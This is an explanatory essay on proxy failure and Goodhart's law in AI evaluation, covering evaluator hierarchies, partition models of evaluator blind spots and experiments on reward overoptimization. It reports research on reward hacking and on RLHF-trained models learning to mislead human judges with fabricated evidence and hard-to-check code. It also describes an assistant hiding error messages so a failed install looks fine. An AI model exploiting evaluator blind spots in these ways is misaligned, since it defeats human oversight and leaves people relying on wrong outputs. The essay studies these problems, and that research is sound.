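# The Highest Evaluator and Proxy Failure That No Evaluator Can Detect

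## Proxies, evaluators and the top of the hierarchy

People often care about something that is hard to measure and steer by something easier. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, for example, and governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* adds step counts, which stand in for health, and citation counts, which stand in for good research. People choose these proxies because they usually go along with what matters. But if people optimize a proxy hard enough, it can go up while the thing they care about stays the same or gets worse. This is called proxy failure, or Goodhart failure, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It matters a good deal in artificial intelligence, where engineers build systems by running long automatic searches for behaviour that scores well on some measure.

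People normally discover a proxy failure by checking more carefully. For example, a school inspector talks to pupils about their test, finds that they memorised the answers, and overrules the scores. The inspector can be wrong too, and a better inspector may then catch the mistake. These checks end with the most careful evaluation anyone can make, which nobody can correct with a better one. AI researchers and philosophers disagree about what success means at that point, and about whether a failure that even this evaluation misses is still a failure.

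The *target* is what a measure ought to stand for. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the target that someone uses to train or select a system. An *optimizer* is any process that searches for outputs with high proxy scores, such as a training algorithm or a headteacher's efforts to move a school up a league table. An *evaluator* is a person, group, model or procedure that judges outputs. *Proxy failure* occurs when optimization raises the proxy score while the target stalls or falls.

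### Goodhart's law

Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, and his claim was narrow: a statistical regularity tends to collapse once an authority leans on it for control. The wording most people know is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. (The slogan's "target" is the number people aim at. That is the proxy, and not the target in the sense just defined.)

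*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. The *regressional* variant follows from the paper's simplest model, in which the measure is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise. Choosing the candidates with the highest M selects partly for G and partly for lucky noise, so their G will on average fall short of their M. This happens with any inexact measure. In the *extremal* variant, the search reaches cases where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register and the readings come out too low. In the *causal* variant, the person using the measure breaks the link by intervening, as when a teacher alters the marks in the register, which changes M without affecting what students learned. The *adversarial* variant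 requires a second agent with its own aims. The stock example, which may be legend, is that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people began breeding them.

How bad the regressional case gets depends on the distribution of the noise. Suppose the goal and the noise are independent, both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and the goal has twice the variance of the noise. A candidate that scores 9 points above average on the measure will then be, on average, 9 × 2/(2 + 1) = 6 points above average on the goal. The gain is smaller than the score suggests, but higher scores still bring higher goal values on average, so this is not a proxy failure under the definition above. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, even though the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero.

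Results differ when noise has heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the distinction depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form by tying large errors to small values of the goal. In their example, the expected goal among candidates scoring above a threshold m falls as (η/m)^(b−1), where η sets the scale of the error and a larger b means a thinner tail. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. They built the example to make a point about dependence between goal and error, and it doesn't describe any particular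 system.

All of this mathematics compares M with the goal, G. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that in real settings we have access to neither the goal nor the discrepancy. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the gap is permanent for general-purpose AI, because nobody can in practice translate everything a developer intends into a formal objective. If they are right, a definition of failure that refers to the target may describe something real, but nobody can use it to check whether failure has happened.

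### Failure without a true target

In practice, people compare the proxy with a more careful evaluation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its proposed objective is how happy the user would be with the robot's work after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. No one can spend that long on every training example, so the robot learns from quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The paper calls the detailed inspection the "true objective function", but strictly speaking it is another evaluation, done with more time. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the same arrangement for language models. Humans have to check carefully whether a response is helpful or accurate, so the company trained a second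 model to predict their preferences and optimized against its predictions.

Researchers often call the more careful look a *gold standard*, meaning a measure they treat as ground truth for a limited purpose. A benchmark's builders can sometimes stipulate what counts as gold. *HARVE* (2026), a method for making reward models (models that score other models' outputs) harder to fool, comes with a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of answers. Each pair has a "gold" answer and a "hacked" one that matches it in length, structure and register but contains one planted fault. The labels work because the builders know which answer they spoiled. The term is used much more loosely in experiments that use one reward model as the gold judge of another.

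Some recent work does not claim to have ground truth. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and looks for reward hacking, the usual name for proxy failure in trained AI systems. Two AI models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, judged the runs. They agreed that 681 runs showed reward hacking, and the study uses their agreement as its label. It also uses a third model to check the first two, and describes that model as "not ground truth".

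This practice suggests defining an *evaluator-relative failure* as a case where a stronger evaluator rejects what a weaker one approved. The definition refers only to verdicts and an ordering of the evaluators who give them, not to the target.

A formal version has existed for some time, though its inventors did not set out to write one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies (ways of behaving) π and π′ such that

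J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average scores a policy earns under each function. Moving from π to π′ is an improvement by the first measure and a loss by the second. Their example is again a cleaning robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen that all matter equally. If the robot earns reward for the attic alone, then cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while by the owner's lights the values are 1 and 2. That pair of reward functions is hackable. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, and the pair is safe despite the missing kitchen.

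The condition does not mark either reward function as the true one, so swapping them changes nothing. Skalse and colleagues find this symmetry counter-intuitive, since they started from a proxy and a true reward function, but it means the condition can be applied to any two evaluators, even when the true function is unknown. The paper's main theorem is that, if policies may involve chance and nothing restricts the choice among them, two reward functions are hackable unless one is constant or both rank all policies identically. Geometrically, each non-constant reward function increases in some direction, and unless the two directions coincide, some step raises one function and lowers the other. So a lower evaluator that ranks policies at all differently from the one above it leaves something to exploit. The theorem does not establish whether an optimizer will find the exploit, and its conclusion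 can fail when there are only finitely many policies, as in the three-room house.

The definition is useful when the target is vague or disputed. Two people who could never agree on what makes advice good may still agree that a reader who checked the sources should overrule one who skimmed. Evaluator-relative failures can also be counted, because each one consists of a pair of verdicts that somebody gave. The definition also suits writers who doubt that there is a target, such as Charlie Steiner, who holds in *Goodhart: Endgame* that people have no "True Values" for an AI to miss.

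An *evaluator hierarchy* is a set of evaluators ordered so that each can correct the one below it, and the *highest evaluator* is the one that no available evaluator can correct. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in code, comes close to a real example of such a hierarchy. A hacked program should pass the tests the AI can see and fail the ones held back. But correct code that runs too slowly can also fail the held-back tests, so people reviewed everything that a model judge or an automated test had flagged. This gave the study a rate of false alarms for each method, but only a lower bound on the amount of hacking, because people never reviewed hacks that nothing had flagged.

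Real evaluators also don't fit neatly into a hierarchy. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of coding agents, an AI judge reads the final program but not the record of the agent's actions, while a mechanical check uses different evidence. The two can disagree, neither outranks the other, and the judge is less capable than the models it grades. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, expects this to be the normal case, with each of two evaluators distinguishing things that the other treats as the same. He adds that certifying one evaluator's limits requires a sharper evaluator, which has its own limits, so the regress "has no privileged end point".

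Some writers place the standard above every existing evaluator. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is part of the work on *scalable oversight* (methods for weaker evaluators to supervise stronger AI systems). It aims for human feedback as good as that of a person who understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and could reflect on the decision without limit. Nobody can consult such a person, but the definition is still evaluator-relative in spirit, since it describes a judge and leaves open what the judge would be right about.

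### Three ways to score a bridge

In a hypothetical example, a city wants a bridge, and a computer program generates designs. Three evaluators score each design out of ten: an automated checker, an engineer with an hour, and a panel of engineers with a month. For simplicity, each evaluator is better than the one before it. The city can't get a better opinion than the panel's.

| Design | Checker | Engineer, one hour | Panel, one month |
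|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A is a plain, middling design, and the evaluators agree about it. An optimizer that works only from the checker's scores has no reason to prefer D to B or C. Suppose B is strong at exactly the points where the checker calculates stress and weak between them. The engineer can see that in an hour and lowers B's score to 4. C's fault is subtler, because its foundations are designed for firmer ground than the site has, and only the panel has time to work through the soil survey. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the checker and the engineer are a hackable pair because they rank A and B in opposite orders, and the engineer and the panel are a hackable pair because they rank A and C in opposite orders.

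On the evaluator-relative definition, whether C counts as a success depends on who happens to be available to evaluate it. C counted as a success, like D, until the panel met, and then it became a failure, although the drawings had not changed. To say that the panel discovered a failure that was there all along is to make a claim about the target, even though it is the natural thing to say about foundations.

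Design D could have two versions, D1 and D2, that both score 9, 9 and 9. D1 is sound, but D2 has a flaw that none of the three evaluators detects, which raises the chance of collapse in a certain kind of storm from one in a million to one in a thousand. A collapse would amount to a fourth evaluator, so in this example the storm never comes and the city takes the bridge down after eighty years. On the evaluator-relative definition, D1 and D2 are equally successful, because no evaluator rejected either of them and there was no stronger evaluator to do so. On the definition that mentions a target, going from A to D2 may well be a proxy failure, because the score rose from 6 to 9 and, if A is sound, the bridge became more dangerous.

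The example raises the question of why the panel's verdict counts. Having more time isn't enough, since a panel could spend its month inspecting the paint. Saying that the panel catches flaws the engineer misses ranks evaluators by how well they track the bridge's soundness, which is the target the definition was supposed to do without. A reply that refers only to evaluators is that the engineer would withdraw the 9 if shown the panel's soil calculation. This reply also works for the engineer and the checker's output, but it doesn't work for the panel, because by hypothesis nobody is in a position to show the panel anything.

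The other question is whether D2 is a failure if nobody could ever tell. Everyone who crossed it ran a thousand times the risk they would have run on D1, and most people will feel that this makes it a failure. But no verdict distinguishes the two designs, so neither the city nor any training process that relies on those verdicts could have used the difference to choose D1. The stipulation that D2 has a flaw is also odd, because nobody in the story is in a position to say so. This seems harmless for a bridge, since steel's strength doesn't depend on whether anyone tests it. If the designs were essays or pieces of moral advice, it would be much less clear what D2's flaw was.

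## What makes a failure undetectable

All three evaluators miss the flaw in bridge design D2 and, by stipulation, always will. Real flaws go undetected for reasons that range from nobody having run an available check to there being no check anyone could ever run that would find the flaw. These cases fall into four grades.

Some failures are *not yet detected*, but events will reveal them. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis stood for forty years before it collapsed in 2007. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the collapse to a design error that left the gusset plates (steel sheets that join the beams of a truss) too weak for the load. The finding suggests that the bridge was unsound from the day it opened, as the Los Angeles Times' *I-35W bridge part designed too thin* pointed out. Engineers already knew how to do the calculation that would have exposed the error, but the designers'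 quality control and the official reviewers both missed it. A news feed tuned for clicks fails in a similar way if its readers a year later regret the evenings they spent on it.

Other failures lie *beyond present evaluators*. The Silver Bridge, between Ohio and West Virginia, collapsed in 1967 after a crack grew in one link of its suspension chain. NTSB (1970) found that no inspection method known at the time could have detected the crack unless someone took the joint apart. When engineers designed the bridge in 1927, nobody knew that this kind of steel could corrode and crack that way in a rural setting. The collapse revealed the flaw, so a fault that today's evaluators can't find may still come to light. In an example that concerns values, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) write in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that community well-being, which recommendation systems can affect, is "extremely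 challenging to measure". A feed that gradually erodes trust between neighbours may do damage that no current survey detects.

A failure is *beyond any feasible evaluator* if nobody could ever build or run an evaluator that finds it. D2 reaches this grade once the city has demolished the bridge, melted the steel and lost the drawings. Facts about the steel determined how the bridge would have stood up to the storm, but nobody can now recover them. Similarly, a woman might follow an adviser's suggestion and turn down a job abroad. Her life might have gone better if she had taken the job, but nobody can run both lives and compare them.

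Finally, a failure might be *beyond even an idealized evaluator*, meaning a judge who has every relevant fact and unlimited time, and makes no errors of reasoning. It's hard to describe such a failure in a bridge, because a judge who knows the position of every atom seems to have nothing left to miss. It's easier to describe one involving values. The judge might approve of breaking a promise to a dying friend, however long they reflect, even though breaking it is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible.

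### Evaluators as partitions

Mahran presents a simple model of how evaluators miss things in a single-author preprint from October 2026. The mathematics is old and short enough to check by hand. Let Σ be the set of things an evaluator might have to judge. The evaluator's *perception map* P takes each input in Σ to whatever the evaluator registers about it. Two inputs s and s′ belong to the same *cell* if P(s) = P(s′), which means the evaluator can't tell them apart. The cells form a partition of Σ, which means they cover it without overlapping.

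Any verdict that the evaluator computes is constant on each cell. The proof takes two lines:

1. The evaluator has only its percept to work from, so its verdict has the form f(s) = g(P(s)) for some function g.
2. If s and s′ share a cell, then P(s) = P(s′), so g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)) and therefore f(s) = f(s′).

Mahran's example is a judge who grades worked solutions to a problem. The reasoning in each solution is valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. The judge's rubric covers only the final answer, so the solutions fall into ten cells, each containing a valid and a flawed solution with the same answer. A longer rubric doesn't help the judge tell the two apart if every line is about the final answer.

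The judge's confidence, like its score, depends only on what it registers, so it is exactly as confident about the flawed solution as about the valid one. If someone asks the judge what it might have missed, it gives the same reply in both cases. (Showing it both solutions side by side is a third input, and the judge may well notice a difference then.) A pass from an evaluator that is too coarse for the job therefore looks just like a pass from an adequate one. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reaches the related conclusion that a finite set of behavioural tests can only narrow down an AI system to a class of systems that would all produce the same results.

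### Adding evaluators

A second evaluator may partition the same inputs differently. The *join* of two partitions puts two inputs in the same cell exactly when both partitions do. In Mahran's example, an observer who reads only the reasoning has two cells, valid and flawed. The join of this observer's partition and the judge's separates all twenty solutions.

An added evaluator sharpens the group exactly when it separates two cases that the existing evaluators all merge. It doesn't have to be a good evaluator in general, and the observer with two cells adds a lot here. A second judge who reads only final answers adds nothing, however careful. Running the same judge many times also adds nothing to the join, although averaging the results may cancel random mistakes. The I-35W case had this structure. The engineering magazine ENR quoted the director of the national association of state highway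 officials as saying that bridge inspections could not have detected the problem. The NTSB recommended that owners calculate loads before modifying bridges of this type. The calculation separates adequate plates from weak ones, even if they look equally sound to an inspector.

Real evaluators seldom form a neat ranking, so it makes sense to treat the highest evaluator as the join of all available evaluators. The join describes what they could tell apart if they pooled everything they registered. No single evaluator has to be able to correct the others. If they exchange only scores out of ten, they may lose some of these distinctions.

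Someone still has to establish that this join is fine enough, which leads back to Mahran's regress of ever sharper evaluators. If there are finitely many inputs, the regress ends once every input has its own cell, but no coarser evaluator can confirm that anyone has reached that point. A coarse evaluator can learn that a sharper one exists if the sharper one gives different replies to two inputs that the coarse one can't tell apart, but it can't check whether those replies are right.

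Planting faults deliberately, as in HARVE, partly gets around this. Whoever plants a fault knows it is there without having to perceive it, and can check whether an evaluator notices. This method can certify an evaluator for faults that somebody knows how to plant, but at the top of the hierarchy the worry is mostly about faults that nobody has thought of.

### Selection within a cell

An evaluator's blind spot may do no harm until something selects for it. Suppose a program writes summaries of medical research, and each summary may or may not be clear, relevant and accurate. The evaluator can see clarity and relevance and gives one point for each. It can't see accuracy, which takes effort because the program has to check its sources. As a target for comparison, suppose clarity and relevance are each worth one point to readers and accuracy is worth two.

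| Clear? | Relevant? | Evaluator's score | Value if inaccurate | Value if accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each row is a cell with two possible summaries. Suppose that before any optimization, half of the summaries are clear, half are relevant and 60% are accurate, and that these three properties are independent. The average score is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the average value is 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2.

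An optimizer that searches for the highest score will end up in the last row. If it picks at random within that cell, 60% of its summaries will still be accurate, and the average value will rise to 2 + 1.2 = 3.2. But suppose that accuracy takes extra effort, which the optimizer counts as a loss of half a point. The accurate summary then nets 1.5 and the inaccurate one nets 2, so the optimizer always picks the inaccurate one. The score has doubled from 1 to 2, while the value has fallen from 2.2 to 2. This is a proxy failure, and any loss above zero would have produced it, because the evaluator doesn't reward accuracy. It can also happen if accurate summaries are simply harder to find, because a search that stops at the first top score will usually stop at an inaccurate one.

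A more careful evaluator might know about its blind spot and try to allow for it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who sees part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest and scores the value it expects. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. When no error appears, the user can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. Lang and colleagues prove that standard training on this feedback favours whatever looks best to the evaluator, provided the same events always produce the same observations.

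In the summaries example, an evaluator who remembers that 60% of summaries are accurate would value the top cell at 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. This is correct before optimization, but the true value afterwards is 2. Lang and colleagues confirm that the discrepancy disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the optimizer behaves, though they consider this case unrealistic.

Collecting more feedback may not help either. A verdict of 3.2 on the top cell fits values of 2 and 4 for its two summaries, but it also fits 3.2 for both, in which case accuracy would be worthless. Lang and colleagues call what the feedback leaves open *ambiguity*. Even when the evaluator's beliefs are known and the feedback is unlimited, ambiguity disappears in some settings but not in others.

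If we add a second evaluator who checks only the sources and gives two points for accuracy, the join has eight cells with one summary in each. The optimizer nets 3.5 from the accurate summary in the last row and 2 from the inaccurate one, so it starts checking sources. If the second evaluator gave only 0.3 points for accuracy, the optimizer would still skip the checking, because the reward has to outweigh the effort of checking. If summaries can also be fair or unfair to the scientists they describe, and fairness takes effort too, the two evaluators together have the same problem with fairness that the first one had with accuracy.

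### Whether finite evaluation guarantees a loss

The example stipulates a tradeoff against accuracy, but limited resources can create such a tradeoff by themselves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world in which attributes compete for resources and the proxy omits some of them. They prove that if optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the optimizer could raise the proxy by shifting some resources from an omitted attribute to a measured one.

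Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and can't go below zero. An optimizer rewarded only for the first two might pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the best possible total of 20. But it will continue to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and the total will drop to about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may be optimal in some cases. They can guarantee an arbitrarily large loss only if, roughly, the omitted attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't keep making up for it.

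Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some loss is inevitable for any optimized AI agent. They assume that quality has N dimensions, that the evaluation covers K of them with K < N, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that it has a limited budget of effort. Quality in each dimension increases with effort, with diminishing returns. The principal (the person the agent works for) has the objective W = w₁q₁ + … + w_N q_N, where qᵢ is the quality in dimension i and every weight wᵢ is positive. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

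- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers, and
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that it doesn't,

where rᵢ > 0 is the reward for dimension i. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to the principal's own objective.

In the proof, the ratio of the agent's weight to the principal's is 1 − λ for every uncovered dimension and larger for every covered one, so the agent moves effort from uncovered dimensions to covered ones. Because returns diminish, only one division of effort maximizes W, and the agent's division therefore gives a lower W.

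The loss can be small. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, with w₁ = w₂ = 1, and the evaluation covers only the first, with r₁ = 1 and λ = 0.5. If quality is the square root of effort and the budget is 100, the best division is 50 and 50, which gives W ≈ 14.1. The agent chooses 80 and 20, which gives W ≈ 13.4, a loss of about 5%.

Wang and Huang's proof requires that some dimensions of quality earn no reward at all. This is a stronger condition than evaluation having fewer dimensions than quality, which they present as the source of the result. If an evaluation produces a single number that happens to equal W, an agent that maximizes it does exactly what the principal wants, even though quality has many dimensions. A single score does discard most of the information about quality and leave most directions uncontrolled, as Wang and Huang object, but the agent only needs a score that rewards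 it for moving in the right direction. So the theorem shows that leaving something valuable out of the reward harms the principal, but not that every finite evaluation leaves something valuable out.

They also argue that omissions will grow as AI agents use more tools, because each tool and each interacting pair of tools adds a dimension of quality. If all pairs interact, ten tools add at least 55 dimensions and a hundred tools add at least 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover at most 50 of the 55, or 500 of the 5,050. These counts don't reflect how important each dimension is, so the actual loss depends on how much the unchecked interactions matter.

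Wang and Huang measure the loss against fixed weights, so its size depends on those weights. Readers can agree that there is some loss without agreeing on exact weights, as long as they agree that something outside the evaluation matters. Suppose one reader of the medical summaries thinks accuracy is worth two points and another thinks it's worth one. Both prefer the accurate summary to the inaccurate one that the optimizer picked, so there is a loss by either standard. They disagree about whether optimization did harm, since the average value fell from 2.2 to 2 for the first reader but rose from 1.6 to 2 for the second. A third reader, who gives accuracy no weight, would find no loss.

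W can also be a stronger evaluator's scoring rule. The theorem then implies that optimizing for a weaker evaluator, which omits things the stronger one gives weight to, produces worse results by the stronger one's standard. This reading needs no true target, but it doesn't apply to the highest evaluator, because no stronger evaluator exists to supply weights for what it leaves out. Someone might hold that good work is whatever the highest evaluator approves, and so deny that this evaluator leaves anything out. Wang and Huang accept that their framework fails if evaluation covers every dimension. Their theorem can't refute this view, because it assumes that the uncovered dimensions have value.

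### An optimizer beyond every evaluator

People sometimes worry that an AI system will exceed every tier of evaluation. In the partition model, this should mean that some cell in the join of all available evaluators contains outputs of different worth, and that the optimizer systematically picks the worse ones. Exceeding each evaluator separately is not enough. A program that can adjust clarity, relevance and accuracy exceeds each of the two summary evaluators taken individually, but their join separates everything the program can produce. The optimizer doesn't need to be cleverer than the evaluators. A crude search that tries the easiest outputs to produce first will settle on the inaccurate summary without measuring accuracy.

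The first three grades of undetectability correspond to joins of larger and larger sets of evaluators: those people have used, all those they have, and all those they could build. By contrast, if the idealized evaluator has every fact, then every input has its own cell and there are no blind spots. It could miss a failure only by reaching a wrong verdict about an input it had full information on.

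Ordinary evaluators can also misjudge things they see, and refining their partitions won't fix that. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railway junction with two switches and so four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. This proxy separates all four settings, yet a strong enough optimizer using it will cause the crash. The paper proves that in any finite world where people consider no state perfect, there is such a proxy that disagrees with them about only one state. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so a proxy could be right about 1,023 of them and still be catastrophic. The theorem shows that such a proxy could pass a test of agreement, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

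The partition model also treats discrimination as all or nothing, but real evaluators notice differences some of the time. Suppose an evaluator picks the better of two summaries 52% of the time, and its errors are independent. After 10,000 comparisons, the majority will almost certainly be right. Repeating the comparison doesn't help if the evaluator can't tell the summaries apart at all. Outputs that are hard to tell apart also don't always sort into separate cells, because A may look the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C look different.

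The model also leaves out how much computation an evaluation takes. An evaluator that can copy a program character by character can distinguish it from every other program, but may be unable to tell which programs are secure. The I-35W failure seems to have been of this kind. A reviewer could presumably read the thickness of the plates off the drawings, but the calculation was missing. We can therefore use the model to show that a coarse evaluator will fail, but not that a fine one will succeed.

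A partition also doesn't show which distinctions matter. An evaluator might distinguish a thousand shades of paint but not sound foundations from unsound ones. Mahran relates his model to a 1953 result by the statistician David Blackwell, who showed when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. By that standard, a finer partition is at least as useful as a coarser one. But when two evaluators each see something the other misses, which one is more useful depends on the decision and its stakes, so it can't be determined from their partitions alone.

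## What experiments can show about the highest evaluator

An experimenter can show that a proxy has failed only by comparing it with something better, such as a specialist's verdict or a list of correct answers. There is nothing better to compare the highest evaluator with, so no experiment can show in this way that it has failed. Researchers can instead produce a failure in a lower evaluator, on tasks where they have the answers, and ask whether the same causes would also affect the highest one.

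### A gold standard by stipulation

The best-known measurements of proxy failure come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which tested how hard one can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse. Human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with those of a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. They used 100,000 of its comparisons between responses to train and test smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

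They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring responses. They measured the amount of optimization by the *KL divergence*, which expresses how far the distribution of responses has moved from where it started. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.6 for n = 4 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R followed

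- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The α term describes the initial rise and the β term describes what pulls the score back down. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and at d = 5 the selected responses are no better than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores.

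The gold model counts as the truth in this experiment only because the experimenters chose to treat it that way. It is also a reward model, and so a proxy for human preferences. If the language model had found a kind of response that the gold model wrongly scored highly, the gold curve would have shown an improvement. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it can't capture the further gap between the gold labels and what people actually intend. OpenAI's post on the mathematics of best-of-n likewise assumes access to the true objective and sets aside the possibility that human preferences are wrong. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may no longer hold once models are capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy, which the models of 2022 were not.

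In a follow-up with the same structure, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of gold comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Intuitively, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M random draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. If K is ample, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the predicted gain by only about 25%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase K in step with log M, since optimizing harder than the data support risks lowering the gold score. Because all M comparisons come from the gold model, adding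 more can bring a proxy up to the gold model's standard but will also pass on its mistakes.

### Experts above, non-experts below

In another design, called *sandwiching*, non-experts work with an AI model that knows more than they do about some subject, and experts then check what the non-experts approved. If a method of oversight brings the non-experts' verdicts close to the experts', researchers hope that the same method would help experts supervise a model that knows more than they do. The experiment can test the method only on non-experts, so applying the result to experts is an extrapolation.

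Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, trace the proposal to Ajeya Cotra in 2021 and describe an early test by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

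That strategy can work well without any oversight. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55 on average. A model gets 60% right, spread evenly over what the participant knows and doesn't know. By answering the 40 and copying the model on the other 60, the participant scores 40 + 36 = 76, more than either would alone. But if a stronger model already gets those 40 right, the participant adds nothing. Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink in this way as models improve, which would make the early result a poor guide to the highest evaluator.

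They also ran two experiments. In one, 192 participants answered questions chosen to be hard for non-specialists. The model, a version of GPT-4, was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the other experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. An expert who did the same with a more capable model might also become more confident, but would have no answer key to check whether that confidence was justified.

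### Training that makes mistakes convincing

People may also get worse at judging outputs because training changes the outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people, or a reward model imitating them, rate highly.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if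 it passed the full set of tests for the problem, about 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues trained one reading model with a reward model built from human verdicts on this task and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. After training, judges approved the models' outputs more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The table shows how often judges accepted a wrong output (the false-positive rate) on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

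| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges tried just as hard as before, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges thought of. The trained reading models made up more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. When Wen and colleagues trained on the correct answers instead, the resulting models misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

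Later work suggests that this reward may not have been typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading task and found that neither reward model received the story, while the model being trained received only the beginning. GPT-4o compared the shortened stories with the full ones and judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model can't check its answers, so training can only make its arguments sound more convincing.

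Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using the full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved but did not fall. They had a small computing budget, reran only this version and did not repeat the study with human judges. Wen's team told them that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions it and most developers would treat it as a bug.

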